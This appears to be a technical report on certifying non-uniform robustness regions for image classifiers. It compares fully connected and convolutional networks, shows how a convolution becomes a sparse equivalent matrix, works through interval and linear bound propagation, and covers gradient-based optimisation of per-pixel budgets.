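# Certifying non-uniform robustness regions: fully connected versus convolutional networks

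## Certified regions and the two kinds of layer

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A robustness certifier rules out such changes around a given input by proving that the trained network assigns the same class to every input in some region around it. Most certifiers describe that region by a single radius that applies to every pixel. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a certifier whose region can extend further along some input features than others. They derived it for fully connected networks, where every neuron in a layer takes input from every neuron in the layer before, and ran all their experiments on such networks. Many image classifiers are instead convolutional, which means they slide one small set of weights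 across the whole image. To handle these, Liu and colleagues rewrite each convolution as a large, mostly zero matrix and treat it as a fully connected layer.

The rewriting is exact, so for the most common certifiers it takes more time and memory but leaves the proved bounds as tight as before. There is little evidence that non-uniform regions are worth having on convolutional networks, because few experiments have measured them there.

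### What a certifier proves

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. Attacking the network, which means searching the permitted region for such a change, is a test that takes little computation. A successful attack shows that the network is vulnerable, but an attack can fail even when a harmful change exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small convolutional network and a handwritten "8". The attack was projected gradient descent, a strong method that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. With 200 steps, 10 random restarts and pixel changes of up to 0.1, the attack found no image that the network misclassified.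 An exhaustive search of the same region found one that the network classified as a "two".

A certifier has to cover the whole region at once. Write c for the class the network predicts at the input x, f_j for its score for class j, and S for the region. The certification problem is to prove that

f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in S and every other class j.

The left-hand side is the margin. Finding its exact minimum takes a lot of computation because the problem is NP-complete for networks built from the usual ReLU neurons (defined below). Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that the exact solver Reluplex could take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. Practical certifiers therefore compute a number that provably lies below the true minimum. If that number is positive, the proof is done.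 If it is negative, the certifier returns "unknown", since the network may be safe and the bound merely loose. The tightness of a bound is how close it is to the true value. On small networks, the bounds of Weng and colleagues certified radii two to three times smaller than the exact ones, but were more than 10,000 times faster to compute.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the standard terms. A method is sound if every case it declares robust is robust, and complete if it recognises every robust case. A method that declares a case robust whenever an attack finds no adversarial example is complete but unsound. A certifier that uses bounds is sound but usually incomplete.

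A certificate that is sound for the network as a mathematical function may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because computers round when they add, and the result can depend on the order of addition. In double precision with downward rounding, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested wrongly passed them. The weakness arises in plain summation, which fully connected and convolutional layers both perform, so neither has an advantage.

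### Uniform and non-uniform regions

Liu and colleagues define the region around an input x as

S = { x + ε ⊙ v : ‖v‖ₚ ≤ 1 }.

Here ε is the budget vector, which lists the maximum change allowed in each input feature, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For p = ∞, the norm ‖v‖ is the largest absolute entry of v, so each feature i can move by up to εᵢ independently of the others, and S is a box. For p = 2, the norm is ordinary length, and S is an ellipsoid. If all entries of ε are equal, the region is uniform, and the box becomes a cube and the ellipsoid a ball.

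Two features are enough to see the difference. Take a linear classifier whose margin at the input is 2, and suppose the margin falls by 4 for each unit added to feature 1 and by 1 for each unit added to feature 2. Over a box with reaches ε₁ and ε₂ the smallest margin is 2 − 4ε₁ − ε₂. The largest regions that just touch the decision boundary are these:

| Region | Reach along feature 1 | Reach along feature 2 | Area |
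|---|---|---|---|
| Square (p = ∞, uniform) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Rectangle (p = ∞, non-uniform) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Circle (p = 2, uniform) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Ellipse (p = 2, non-uniform) | 0.35 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

A uniform region stops growing once it touches the boundary at any point. A non-uniform region can give up some reach along the sensitive feature and gain more along the tolerant one. The first reason for interest in non-uniform regions is therefore their larger certified volume. The effect compounds over hundreds of features. MNIST's handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a box whose reaches are 10% larger on (geometric) average has about 10³² times the volume. This is why Liu and colleagues, who search for the ε with the largest product of entries, report the geometric mean of the reaches instead of the volume.

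A region with more volume can still leave out harmless changes that a smaller one certifies. The rectangle above, for example, excludes a change of 0.3 to both features, which the square certifies. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) calls one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's, and it measures volume separately. It also plots the best regions for two inputs to a toy classifier. At one input the decision boundary curves around the point and the best ellipse is nearly a circle, while at the other the ellipse is considerably larger. The gain depends on the shape of the boundary near the input, so a figure measured on one kind of network may not apply to another.

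The second reason is that the budget vector can be used to rank the features by robustness. In the linear example, the best rectangle has reaches in the ratio 1 to 4, the inverse of the ratio of the two sensitivities, and a smaller reach means that the decision depends more on that feature. No such formula exists for networks, and Liu and colleagues propose the optimised ε as a measure of how robust each feature is. This measure is relative, because each feature's reach depends on how far the others can move. In the linear example, feature 2 could move by 2 on its own before the class changed, but the rectangle allows it only half that because feature 1 may move at the same time.

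Some evidence for the volume argument comes from convolutional networks. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, start with a box around a set of successful attacks and shrink it until a certifier can prove that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout. On their largest network, a convolutional one with about 62,000 neurons for small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the median box held about 10⁵⁷³ distinct images when each side could shrink by its own amount, and about 10³⁸⁰ when all sides had to shrink equally. The mathematics is the same as in ordinary certification, but the boxes sit around adversarial examples, where the boundary may look quite different from the boundary near a correctly classified photograph. Dimitrov and colleagues had to use a fully connected network for their direct comparison with Liu and colleagues,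 because the released code of the earlier work worked only with that kind.

Other work uses randomized smoothing, which certifies the average vote of a network over randomly perturbed copies of the input and needs only the network's outputs. Eiras and colleagues obtain their non-uniform regions this way. More recently, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) fits different amounts of noise to different parts of an image. These certificates hold for the averaged classifier, which is a different function from the underlying network.

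### Fully connected and convolutional layers

A fully connected layer turns a list of inputs a into a list of outputs z by

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ + bᵢ, or in short z = Wa + b,

with a separate weight Wᵢⱼ for every pair of output and input, and a constant bᵢ for each output. A convolutional layer keeps its inputs arranged as an image and applies the same kernel K at each position (r, s):

z[k, r, s] = Σ K[k, c, i, j] · a[c, r + i, s + j] + b[k].

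The sum runs over the input channels c (for example, red, green and blue) and over the rows i and columns j of the kernel. The index k identifies the output channel. With a single 3 × 3 kernel and no padding, a convolutional layer applied to an MNIST digit has 26 × 26 = 676 outputs and only 9 weights. A fully connected layer between the same 784 inputs and 676 outputs has 529,984 weights.

Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine, meaning they compute weighted sums plus constants, so Gowal and colleagues write both as Wa + b. For a convolution, most entries of W are zero and the rest are copies of the kernel's weights. A program can compute Wa + b without storing the zeros, but according to *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018), certifiers of the time often converted convolutions to fully connected layers, which could make certification less efficient.

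A nonlinear step, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), separates consecutive affine layers. The ReLU replaces each number z with max(0, z). Many convolutional networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of the image.

Certificates also often use a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. Eiras and colleagues prove that if no class score has a Lipschitz constant above L, the prediction stays the same under every perturbation of length at most (margin)/(2L). For example, a margin of 0.6 and L = 1.5 give a certified radius of 0.2. The main difficulty is finding a tight bound L, since a loose one makes the radius too small to be useful.

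### Bounding one ReLU neuron

The commonest certifiers bound the margin layer by layer. The cheapest of them is interval propagation, which Liu and colleagues call the "simple algorithm". It stores a range for each neuron, as a centre μ and a radius r. An affine layer turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. At the input, μ is x and r is the budget vector ε. Gowal and colleagues start with equal entries in r, though the formulas work just as well with unequal ones. Indeed *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) gives its boxes a separate radius in every coordinate from the outset.

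Suppose the input z to a ReLU neuron has such a range [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the neuron outputs z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero. In either case, a straight line describes the neuron exactly. Certifiers lose tightness in the remaining case, l < 0 < u. For example, if l = −1 and u = 3, interval propagation applies the ReLU to the two endpoints and gives the output range [0, 3]. That range is correct, but it doesn't record how the output depends on z. The certifier must therefore allow for every input-output pair in a rectangle 4 wide and 3 high, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates.

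Linear bound propagation, the "quadratic algorithm" of Liu and colleagues, keeps the link between the ReLU's input and output by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l). Here the slope is 3/4 and the line is 0.75(z + 1). For the lower line, Weng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use the parallel through the origin, 0.75z. The vertical gap between the lines is 0.75 everywhere, and the area between them is 3, compared with 12 for the rectangle. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), who introduced the certifier CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, observe that any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower line. They take slope 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and slope 0 otherwise. Here the slope is 1, so the lower line is z and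 the area falls to 2.

For this neuron alone, the lines are worse than the interval in one respect, because at z = −1 the line 0.75z allows an output of −0.75, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The lines help at the next layer. Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 3, the hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 2), and the margin is h₂ − h₁. The margin's true range is [1, 2], so the network is robust on this region.

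- Interval propagation has h₁ in [0, 3] and h₂ in [1, 5]. It must allow for the smallest h₂ together with the largest h₁, although no single x produces both, and arrives at [−2, 5]. The certifier answers "unknown".
- Linear bound propagation has h₂ = x + 2 exactly and h₁ at most 0.75(x + 1). The margin is therefore at least 0.25x + 1.25, which is never below 1 on this region, and the certifier proves robustness. With the parallel lower line the upper bound is 2.75, and with the lower line of Zhang and colleagues it is exactly 2.

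The x in h₂ has partly cancelled the x in h₁. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a current tool, explains in the same way why linear methods generally produce much tighter bounds. In a deeper network, the certifier starts from the margin and works backwards, substituting the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its weight, until only the input is left. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof language Lean, describes the result as bounds on each neuron that are affine in the input, and notes that the method extends beyond simple chains of layers. A newer variant, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient descent, which is slower but gives even tighter bounds.

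Either method can give the tighter bound on a particular neuron, so Liu and colleagues run both and keep the better bound each time. Interval propagation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, since it only multiplies matrices by vectors. Linear bound propagation is much slower. It needs a range [l, u] for every neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines, so it repeats the substitution for each layer in turn, and each repetition multiplies matrices by matrices. The number of those products grows with the square of the number of layers, hence the name "quadratic", and the work in each grows with the cube of the layer width if the matrices are dense.

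## A convolution written as a sparse matrix

For a convolutional layer, most entries of those matrices are zero. A fully connected layer with such a sparse matrix computes the same function as the convolution, up to rounding.

### Building the matrix

Take three inputs a₀, a₁, a₂ and the one-dimensional kernel (1, −1). The kernel fits at two positions, so the layer has two outputs, z₀ = a₀ − a₁ and z₁ = a₁ − a₂. Collecting the coefficients gives a matrix with two rows and three columns:

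| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₀ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| z₁ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each row contains the kernel, one place further right than in the row above, and zeros everywhere else. *The Convolution Exponential and Generalized Sylvester Flows* (2020) calls this an "equivalent matrix".

An image must first be flattened into a list by reading its pixels row by row. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) shows the resulting 4 × 16 matrix for a 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 image. Its top row contains the three rows of the kernel with a single zero between consecutive rows, because the image is one pixel wider than the kernel. Moving the kernel one pixel to the right shifts this pattern by one column, and moving it down one pixel shifts the pattern by four columns, the width of the image. A Toeplitz matrix has constant diagonals. The matrix for an image repeats whole blocks along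 its diagonals, and each block is itself Toeplitz. With several channels, as *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) explains, the full matrix contains one such block matrix for each pair of input and output channels.

The general rule follows from the formula for a convolutional layer, z[k, r, s] = Σ K[k, c, i, j] · a[c, r + i, s + j] + b[k]. Let the input channels have height H and width V, let the output channels have height H′ and width V′, and count everything from zero. Output (k, r, s) then gets the row number

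p = k·H′V′ + r·V′ + s,

and input (c, u, v) gets the column number

q = c·HV + u·V + v.

For an f × f kernel the entries of the equivalent matrix M are

M[p, q] = K[k, c, u − r, v − s] if u − r and v − s both lie between 0 and f − 1, and 0 otherwise.

We can check the rule by multiplying row p by the flattened input. The sum runs over all c, u and v, but the zeros remove every input outside the kernel's window. Substituting i = u − r and j = v − s in the remaining terms gives the original formula. If the layer moves its kernel t pixels at a time and pads the image with P rows and columns of zeros, u − tr + P replaces u − r and v − ts + P replaces v − s. The constant b[k] appears once for each position in channel k.

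Published versions of the index rule contain small errors. In the appendix of Liu and colleagues, the rows run over inputs and the columns over outputs, which is the transpose of what their own product requires, and the input height appears in one place where the output height belongs. For a 28 × 28 image, a 3 × 3 kernel and five output channels, that formula would place an entry in column 3,429 of a matrix with 3,380 columns. *Unified Sparse-Matrix Representations for Diverse Neural Architectures* (2025) correctly argues that a matrix whose rows contain the kernel at the right offsets gives the same output as the convolution, but its index rule slides the kernel along the flattened image without stopping at the edges. As a result, some matrix rows combine pixels from the right edge of the image with pixels from the left edge one row down. These errors are easy to fix, and none of them affects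 the argument that an exact matrix exists.

Flattening an image does not affect the certificate, because it only rearranges the pixels. Neither the largest entry of a perturbation nor its length depends on the arrangement, so the region S contains the same images. The ReLU acts on each number separately, so it gives the same values on a list as on an image. Max-pooling is not affine, so it has no equivalent matrix and a certifier must bound it separately in either form.

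The only remaining difference is rounding. A row of M gives the same products as the convolution, plus some zeros, but two programs may add them in different orders and so round differently. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2020) presents GPUPoly, a certifier whose bounds account for this. GPUPoly replaces each coefficient with a small interval, rounds the lower ends down and the upper ends up, and widens every sum enough to cover any order of addition. These precautions double the memory and more than double the arithmetic.

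### The price of the zeros

The waste in the matrix form depends on how a program stores it. One small network design that Boopathy and colleagues tested on MNIST digits has 3 × 3 kernels, five filters (output channels) per layer and no padding. The first layer turns 28 × 28 pixels into five channels of 26 × 26, or 3,380 outputs. The second turns these into five channels of 24 × 24, or 2,880 outputs. Each output of the first layer depends on 9 pixels, and each output of the second depends on 45 numbers, 9 from each of the five channels.

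| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the equivalent matrix | 3,380 × 784 | 2,880 × 3,380 |
| All entries | 2,649,920 | 9,734,400 |
| Non-zero entries | 30,420 | 129,600 |
| Distinct weights | 45 | 225 |
| Dense storage | 10.6 MB | 38.9 MB |
| Sparse storage | 0.26 MB | 1.05 MB |
| Kernel storage | 180 bytes | 900 bytes |

The storage figures are based on four bytes per number and exclude the constants b. The sparse figures are for the compressed sparse row format, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes as the usual choice. This format stores each non-zero value with its column number, plus a running count of the non-zeros row by row. It omits the zeros, which make up almost 99% of both matrices, but still stores every copy of every weight. In the first layer, each of the 45 weights appears 676 times.

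Even the dense matrices for a network this small fit easily into a computer's memory, but the number of entries grows with the square of the number of pixels. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in classifiers of ordinary photographs, has an equivalent matrix with about 10¹³ entries. Storing it would take about 41 terabytes in dense form and 15 gigabytes in sparse form, while the 3 × 3 kernels take about 150 kilobytes. According to *The Convolution Exponential and Generalized Sylvester Flows*, programs never store the equivalent matrix in practice, and it is useful because it lets people apply linear algebra to convolutions, for example to compute their norms.

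Some methods cannot skip the zeros. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a certifier that multiplies matrices under encryption-like protection, so that the participants do not reveal their data to each other. The certifier treats every matrix as dense, and how much data the participants exchange grows with the matrix's full dimensions. For ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, the projected traffic is on the order of terabytes.

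*An Equivalence of Fully Connected Layer and Convolutional Layer* (2017) describes a different way to turn a convolution into a matrix product, one that most deep-learning programmers will have met first. The program copies the patch of pixels under each kernel position into a row of a new matrix, then multiplies that matrix by the small matrix of kernel weights. For the first MNIST layer, it multiplies a 676 × 9 matrix of pixels by a 9 × 5 matrix of weights. The outputs are the same, but the large matrix now contains the image instead of the weights, and each interior pixel appears in it nine times. A certifier that treated those nine copies as separate inputs would allow them to take different values, which could loosen its bounds. In the equivalent matrix, each pixel has a single column, which matches its single entry in the budget vector.

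### What survives when layers are combined

Interval propagation never multiplies two weight matrices together, so it needs only the kernels. Linear bound propagation does multiply them, and the product keeps only part of a convolution's structure.

Two convolutions with nothing in between combine into another convolution. Apply the kernel (1, −1) to four inputs, and then apply it again to the three results. The outputs are

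y₀ = z₀ − z₁ = a₀ − 2a₁ + a₂ and y₁ = z₁ − z₂ = a₁ − 2a₂ + a₃,

so the combined layer has the single kernel (1, −2, 1). Now put a ReLU between the two layers. With the parallel lines of Liu and colleagues, each ReLU has a single slope. Call these slopes d₀, d₁ and d₂ for the three hidden neurons. Leaving out the constant terms, the coefficients become

- for y₀: d₀ on a₀, −(d₀ + d₁) on a₁, and d₁ on a₂;
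- for y₁: d₁ on a₁, −(d₁ + d₂) on a₂, and d₂ on a₃.

With slopes of 0.75, 0.5 and 1, for instance, y₀ has the coefficients (0.75, −1.25, 0.5) and y₁ has (0.5, −1.5, 1). Each output still depends on three neighbouring inputs, but the two outputs no longer share weights. The certifier has computed M₂DM₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes. This product would be a convolution again only if the slopes were equal at every position.

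The slopes differ because each depends on its neuron's range [l, u], which in turn depends on the pixel values under the kernel. Linear bound propagation therefore loses the weight sharing even under a uniform budget, and a non-uniform budget removes no further structure.

Boopathy and colleagues write the combined bound as a convolution whose kernel changes with position. Their formula also covers upper and lower lines with different slopes. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same structure for a one-dimensional network with seven inputs and two kernels of width three. Their software stores the original layers as shared kernels, the ReLU slopes as a diagonal matrix, and the products as windows of separate coefficients. The windows are three wide after the ReLU and five wide at the input. Because their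 widths and positions depend only on the network's architecture, the software computes them once and reuses them for other input regions.

What remains, then, is locality. The part of a layer that can influence a given neuron is the neuron's receptive field, and Müller and colleagues compute its width by a recurrence. Start from width 1 at the neuron itself. Each step back through a layer with kernel width f and stride t (the number of pixels the kernel moves at a time) turns a width w into

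(w − 1)·t + f.

For 3 × 3 kernels and stride 1, the receptive field widths in successive layers are 3, 5 and 7. With stride 2 they would be 3, 7 and 15. The receptive field always includes every channel, so neurons at the same position in different channels share it.

In the MNIST network, the bound on a neuron in the second layer has at most 5 × 5 = 25 non-zero coefficients on the pixels. All 2,880 neurons in that layer together need 72,000 coefficients, about 3% of the 2.26 million in a dense matrix. A neuron in the third layer depends on 7 × 7 = 49 of the 784 pixels, or 6%. The saving shrinks in deeper layers and disappears at a final fully connected layer, where each class score can depend on the whole image. But that layer has only ten neurons, one for each digit. Most of the computation is in the hidden layers because, as Müller and colleagues point out, they typically contain orders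 of magnitude more neurons than the output layer.

General-purpose sparse formats suit these windows poorly. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, observe that such formats record the position of every entry, which adds a large overhead to each coefficient, whereas the matrices in a certifier consist of regular blocks. DeepPoly, an earlier certifier for CPUs, stored a neuron index with every coefficient. GPUPoly instead packs each window into a small dense matrix and calculates its position from the strides. One step of its backward substitution amounts to a transposed convolution for each neuron, the same operation that carries gradients back through a convolutional layer during training. GPUPoly uses the kernel directly and never builds M. Timed comparisons later in the report measure how much time this saves.

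### A separate budget for every pixel

The budget vector ε enters the calculation at the first layer, where the certifier multiplies it by |M| to get the half-widths of the outputs' ranges. Since |M| is the equivalent matrix of the kernel without its minus signs, the half-width for output (k, r, s) is

h[k, r, s] = Σ |K[k, c, i, j]| · ε[c, r + i, s + j].

The program arranges the budget vector as an image and convolves it with |K|. For the kernel (1, −1) and the budgets ε = (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), the half-widths of the ranges of z₀ and z₁ are 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. z₀ reaches its maximum when a₀ rises by 0.1 and a₁ falls by 0.3.

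At this layer, the budgets vary between positions but the kernel |K| is the same everywhere, so weight sharing is fully preserved. With a uniform budget and no padding, the formula reduces to one number per output channel, the common ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A program that uses this shortcut has to replace it with a convolution to handle non-uniform budgets. The convolution takes about as much computation as running the layer once more. Code that already accepts a separate range for each pixel needs no change. For example, TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Operators.Conv* takes a box with the shape of the input image and computes a minimum and a maximum for each output position.

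For an ellipsoid (p = 2), the half-width is the square root of Σ K²·ε², so the program convolves the squared kernel with the squared budgets and takes the square root of the result. In the example this gives 0.32 and 0.36, which are smaller than the half-widths for the box because the pixels can't all reach their limits at once.

Linear bound propagation uses the budget again each time a substitution arrives at the input. Suppose the lower bound on some neuron is Σ A_q·x_q + B, where the coefficients A_q form one of the windows described above. Over a box around the input, its smallest value is

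Σ A_q·x_q + B − Σ |A_q|·ε_q.

Boopathy and colleagues' formula multiplies a norm of A by a single ε. For a non-uniform region, ε moves inside the norm, so that each coefficient is multiplied by the budget of its own pixel. The budget affects the other formulas only through the ranges [l, u], so their form does not change.

### Why both forms give the same bound

A certifier of this kind uses a layer's weights only to multiply M or |M| by a vector and to multiply a matrix of coefficients by M. The convolutional form computes the same products without the zeros. If two certifiers, one using each form, start from the same region, they find the same ranges for the first layer. If they also choose ReLU lines by the same rule, they get the same lines, then the same ranges for the next layer, and so on up to the margin. With the same relaxation and order of operations, the two forms therefore prove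 the same bound in exact arithmetic. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for their storage scheme, which covers shared kernels, diagonals and windows.

Boopathy and colleagues ran their convolutional certifier on an eight-layer network for MNIST digits, then converted the network to fully connected form and ran CROWN on it. The average certified radii were nearly identical. With the same ReLU lines, they were 0.0203 in both cases for p = ∞, and 0.0735 against 0.0734 for p = 2. With the adaptive choice of lines, both forms gave 0.0237 for p = ∞ and 0.0877 for p = 2. These averages cover only ten images, but because the equivalence is an algebraic identity, a few close matches are good evidence that the code is right.

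In the same experiments, on a four-layer network, the convolutional certifier proved an average radius of 0.0491, which is 21% larger than the 0.0406 proved by the fully connected certifier of Weng and colleagues. This larger difference comes from the adaptive lower lines, not from how the certifier handles convolutions. When Boopathy and colleagues gave their own certifier the parallel lines of the older method, it also proved 0.0406.

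The order of operations can matter just as much. Suppose an average-pooling layer, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, directly follows the convolution with kernel (1, −1). The mean of z₀ and z₁ is (a₀ − a₂)/2, since a₁ cancels. If the program merges the two layers before it computes a range, the half-width under the budgets above is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. If it propagates intervals through the layers one at a time, the half-width is (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. Both results are valid, and a program can obtain either one with matrices or with kernels. Conversion software that merges adjacent affine layers could thus tighten an interval bound without changing the function the network computes.

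## Deriving a certifier for non-uniform regions

A bound on the margin can prove that a given budget vector is safe. Liu and colleagues treat this bound as a function of the budget vector and follow its gradient to search for the largest safe box.

### The objective

For an input x of class c, they want the budget vector ε that solves this problem:

minimise −Σᵢ log εᵢ, subject to f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) ≥ δ for every x′ in S and every other class j.

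Here δ is a small positive constant. Minimising the negative sum of logarithms maximises the product of the reaches, and so the volume of the box. The logarithms also avoid numerical underflow. If 784 pixels each have a reach of 0.03, the product is about 10⁻¹¹⁹⁴, which is too small for double precision, while the sum of logarithms is about −2,749.

Because the exact problem is intractable, Liu and colleagues replace its constraint with

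l_c − u_j ≥ δ,

where l_c is a certified lower bound on the score of class c over the region, and u_j is a certified upper bound on the score of class j. Any ε that meets this stricter condition is safe, but the best of them may describe a smaller box than the true optimum.

Some of the loss comes from bounding the two scores separately. Suppose f_c = h + 1 and f_j = h, where the hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 1. The margin is always 1, yet l_c − u_j = 1 − 1 = 0. A program can avoid this by subtracting row j of the last weight matrix from row c before computing any bounds, so that h cancels.

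### Bounds that depend on the budget

Liu and colleagues enclose each activation σ, whose input z lies in [l, u], between two parallel lines:

kz + m⁻ ≤ σ(z) ≤ kz + m⁺.

For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, these are the parallel lines described earlier, with k = u/(u − l), m⁻ = 0 and m⁺ = −ul/(u − l). The method also covers other monotonic activations, such as the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues find the slopes for these activations numerically, but Liu and colleagues need a formula because they later differentiate it.

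Because the lines are parallel, a whole layer of activations equals Dz + m, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes and m is an unknown vector between m⁻ and m⁺. The input has the same form, x + m₁, with m₁ between −ε and ε. Substituting one layer into the next gives

z = φ + Σₛ Mₛmₛ.

The vector φ is known, and the matrix Mₛ describes how the unknown part of layer s affects the current layer. To move on to a next layer with weights W and constants b, the program

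- replaces every existing Mₛ with W D Mₛ;
- adds a new matrix, equal to W, for the newest unknown;
- replaces φ with W D φ + b.

For a convolution, W is the equivalent matrix. The lower bound on a neuron uses each unknown's minimum where its coefficient is positive and its maximum where the coefficient is negative. The upper bound does the opposite. Liu and colleagues point out that CROWN needs four such lists of matrices, and therefore much more memory, because its upper and lower lines can have different slopes.

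At every layer the program also computes the interval bounds and keeps whichever bound is tighter. (The main algorithm as printed omits the constants b from the interval bounds, which would make them invalid. The version in the appendix includes them.)

Liu and colleagues use two toy networks to show why it is worth computing both. Each network has two inputs, which start equal and can each move by ε. The first network has one hidden neuron, ReLU(a(x₁ − x₂)), and outputs b times its value, where a and b are positive. The second adds another hidden neuron, ReLU(a(x₂ − x₁)), and outputs b times the sum of the two.

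| Network | True range | Interval propagation | Linear bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden neuron | [0, 2abε] | [0, 2abε] | [−abε, 2abε] |
| Two hidden neurons | [0, 2abε] | [0, 4abε] | [0, 2abε] |

The input to each hidden neuron lies between −2aε and 2aε, so the linear bounds on its ReLU have slope 1/2. In the first network, linear bound propagation writes the output as ½ab(x₁ − x₂) plus an unknown between 0 and abε. This gives a lower bound of −abε, although the true output is never negative. Interval propagation applies the ReLU to the endpoints and gets the exact range. In the second network, interval propagation overestimates the maximum because it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. Linear bound propagation gets the exact range because the terms ½ab(x₁ − x₂) and ½ab(x₂ − x₁) cancel.

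A tighter range at one layer also brings the bounding lines closer together at the next, so on a deeper network the combination can give tighter bounds than either method alone. As a rule of thumb, Liu and colleagues expect interval propagation to do better on shallow or narrow networks and for large perturbations, and linear bound propagation to do better on wide layers, where more terms can cancel. They illustrate this with small random networks. The rule is hard to apply to a convolutional layer, which has many neurons but few inputs to each.

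### From one radius to a vector

A uniform region has one unknown, its radius, which binary search finds quickly. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) uses 15 steps. The search assumes that if certification fails at one radius, it also fails at every larger one. That holds for the network itself and for interval bounds, but linear bounds do not guarantee it. For example, the lower linear bound on a ReLU has slope 0.5 on the range [−1, 1], so the lowest output it allows at z = 1 is 0.5. On the wider range [−1, 3], the slope is 0.75 and the lowest output allowed at z = 1 rises to 0.75. Binary search may therefore miss a larger radius that the certifier could prove. The radius it returns is still valid, because the certifier has checked it.

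With 784 reaches, even ten candidate values for each would give 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Nor is there a natural order to search them in, since one box may be wider along some pixels and narrower along others. The gradient tells the program how much of the margin each extra bit of reach uses up. If only one competing class limits the box, then at the optimum

εᵢ · |∂(l_c − u_j)/∂εᵢ| is the same for every feature i.

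At the optimum, every feature uses an equal share of the margin, to first order. In the earlier linear example, with sensitivities of 4 and 1, the best rectangle has reaches of 0.25 and 1.00, so both features use the same amount (4 × 0.25 = 1 × 1.00). In a network, the derivatives change as the box grows, so the program has to approach the optimum in small steps.

To differentiate the bounds, the program applies the chain rule through all the formulas above. At the first layer, the lower bound is Wx + b − |W|ε, whose derivative with respect to ε is −|W|. The ranges of the first layer determine the slopes and offsets of its ReLUs, which have derivatives of their own. For example,

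∂k/∂u = −l/(u − l)² and ∂m⁺/∂l = −u²/(u − l)².

For l = −1 and u = 3, these are 1/16 and −9/16, so lowering l by 0.1 raises the upper line by about 0.056. Where the program chooses between an interval bound and a linear bound, it uses the derivative of the tighter one.

Liu and colleagues give two ways to do this calculation. One is ordinary back-propagation, and the other computes each layer's derivatives alongside its bounds. They consider the second useful when several machines share the work, but for images it can take a lot of memory. In the small MNIST network described earlier, the matrix from the 784 pixels to the second layer has 2.26 million entries, so its derivative with respect to all 784 budgets has 1.8 billion entries and takes up about 7 GB. Back-propagation works backwards from nine numbers, one for each competing class, and never builds this array.

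### The optimisation loop

Write v_j for l_c − u_j − δ, which must not be negative. Liu and colleagues introduce a slack variable y_j ≥ 0 for each competing class, so that the condition becomes v_j = y_j. They then apply the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds two terms to the objective:

−Σᵢ log εᵢ + Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − yⱼ) + (ρ/2) Σⱼ (vⱼ − yⱼ)².

The best slack is yⱼ = max(0, vⱼ + λⱼ/ρ). The program then repeats two steps. It minimises the expression over ε by gradient descent, and then adds ρ(vⱼ − yⱼ) to each multiplier λⱼ, which starts at zero. If the box breaks a constraint, its multiplier becomes negative, and the penalty for breaking it increases in the next round. With multipliers, a moderate ρ is enough, whereas a method with only the squared penalty would have to raise ρ towards infinity, which makes the problem numerically unstable.

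The program optimises ζ, with εᵢ = ζᵢ², so that no reach can become negative. It also limits the length of the gradient, because the derivative of −log εᵢ is −1/εᵢ, whose magnitude grows without limit as εᵢ approaches zero.

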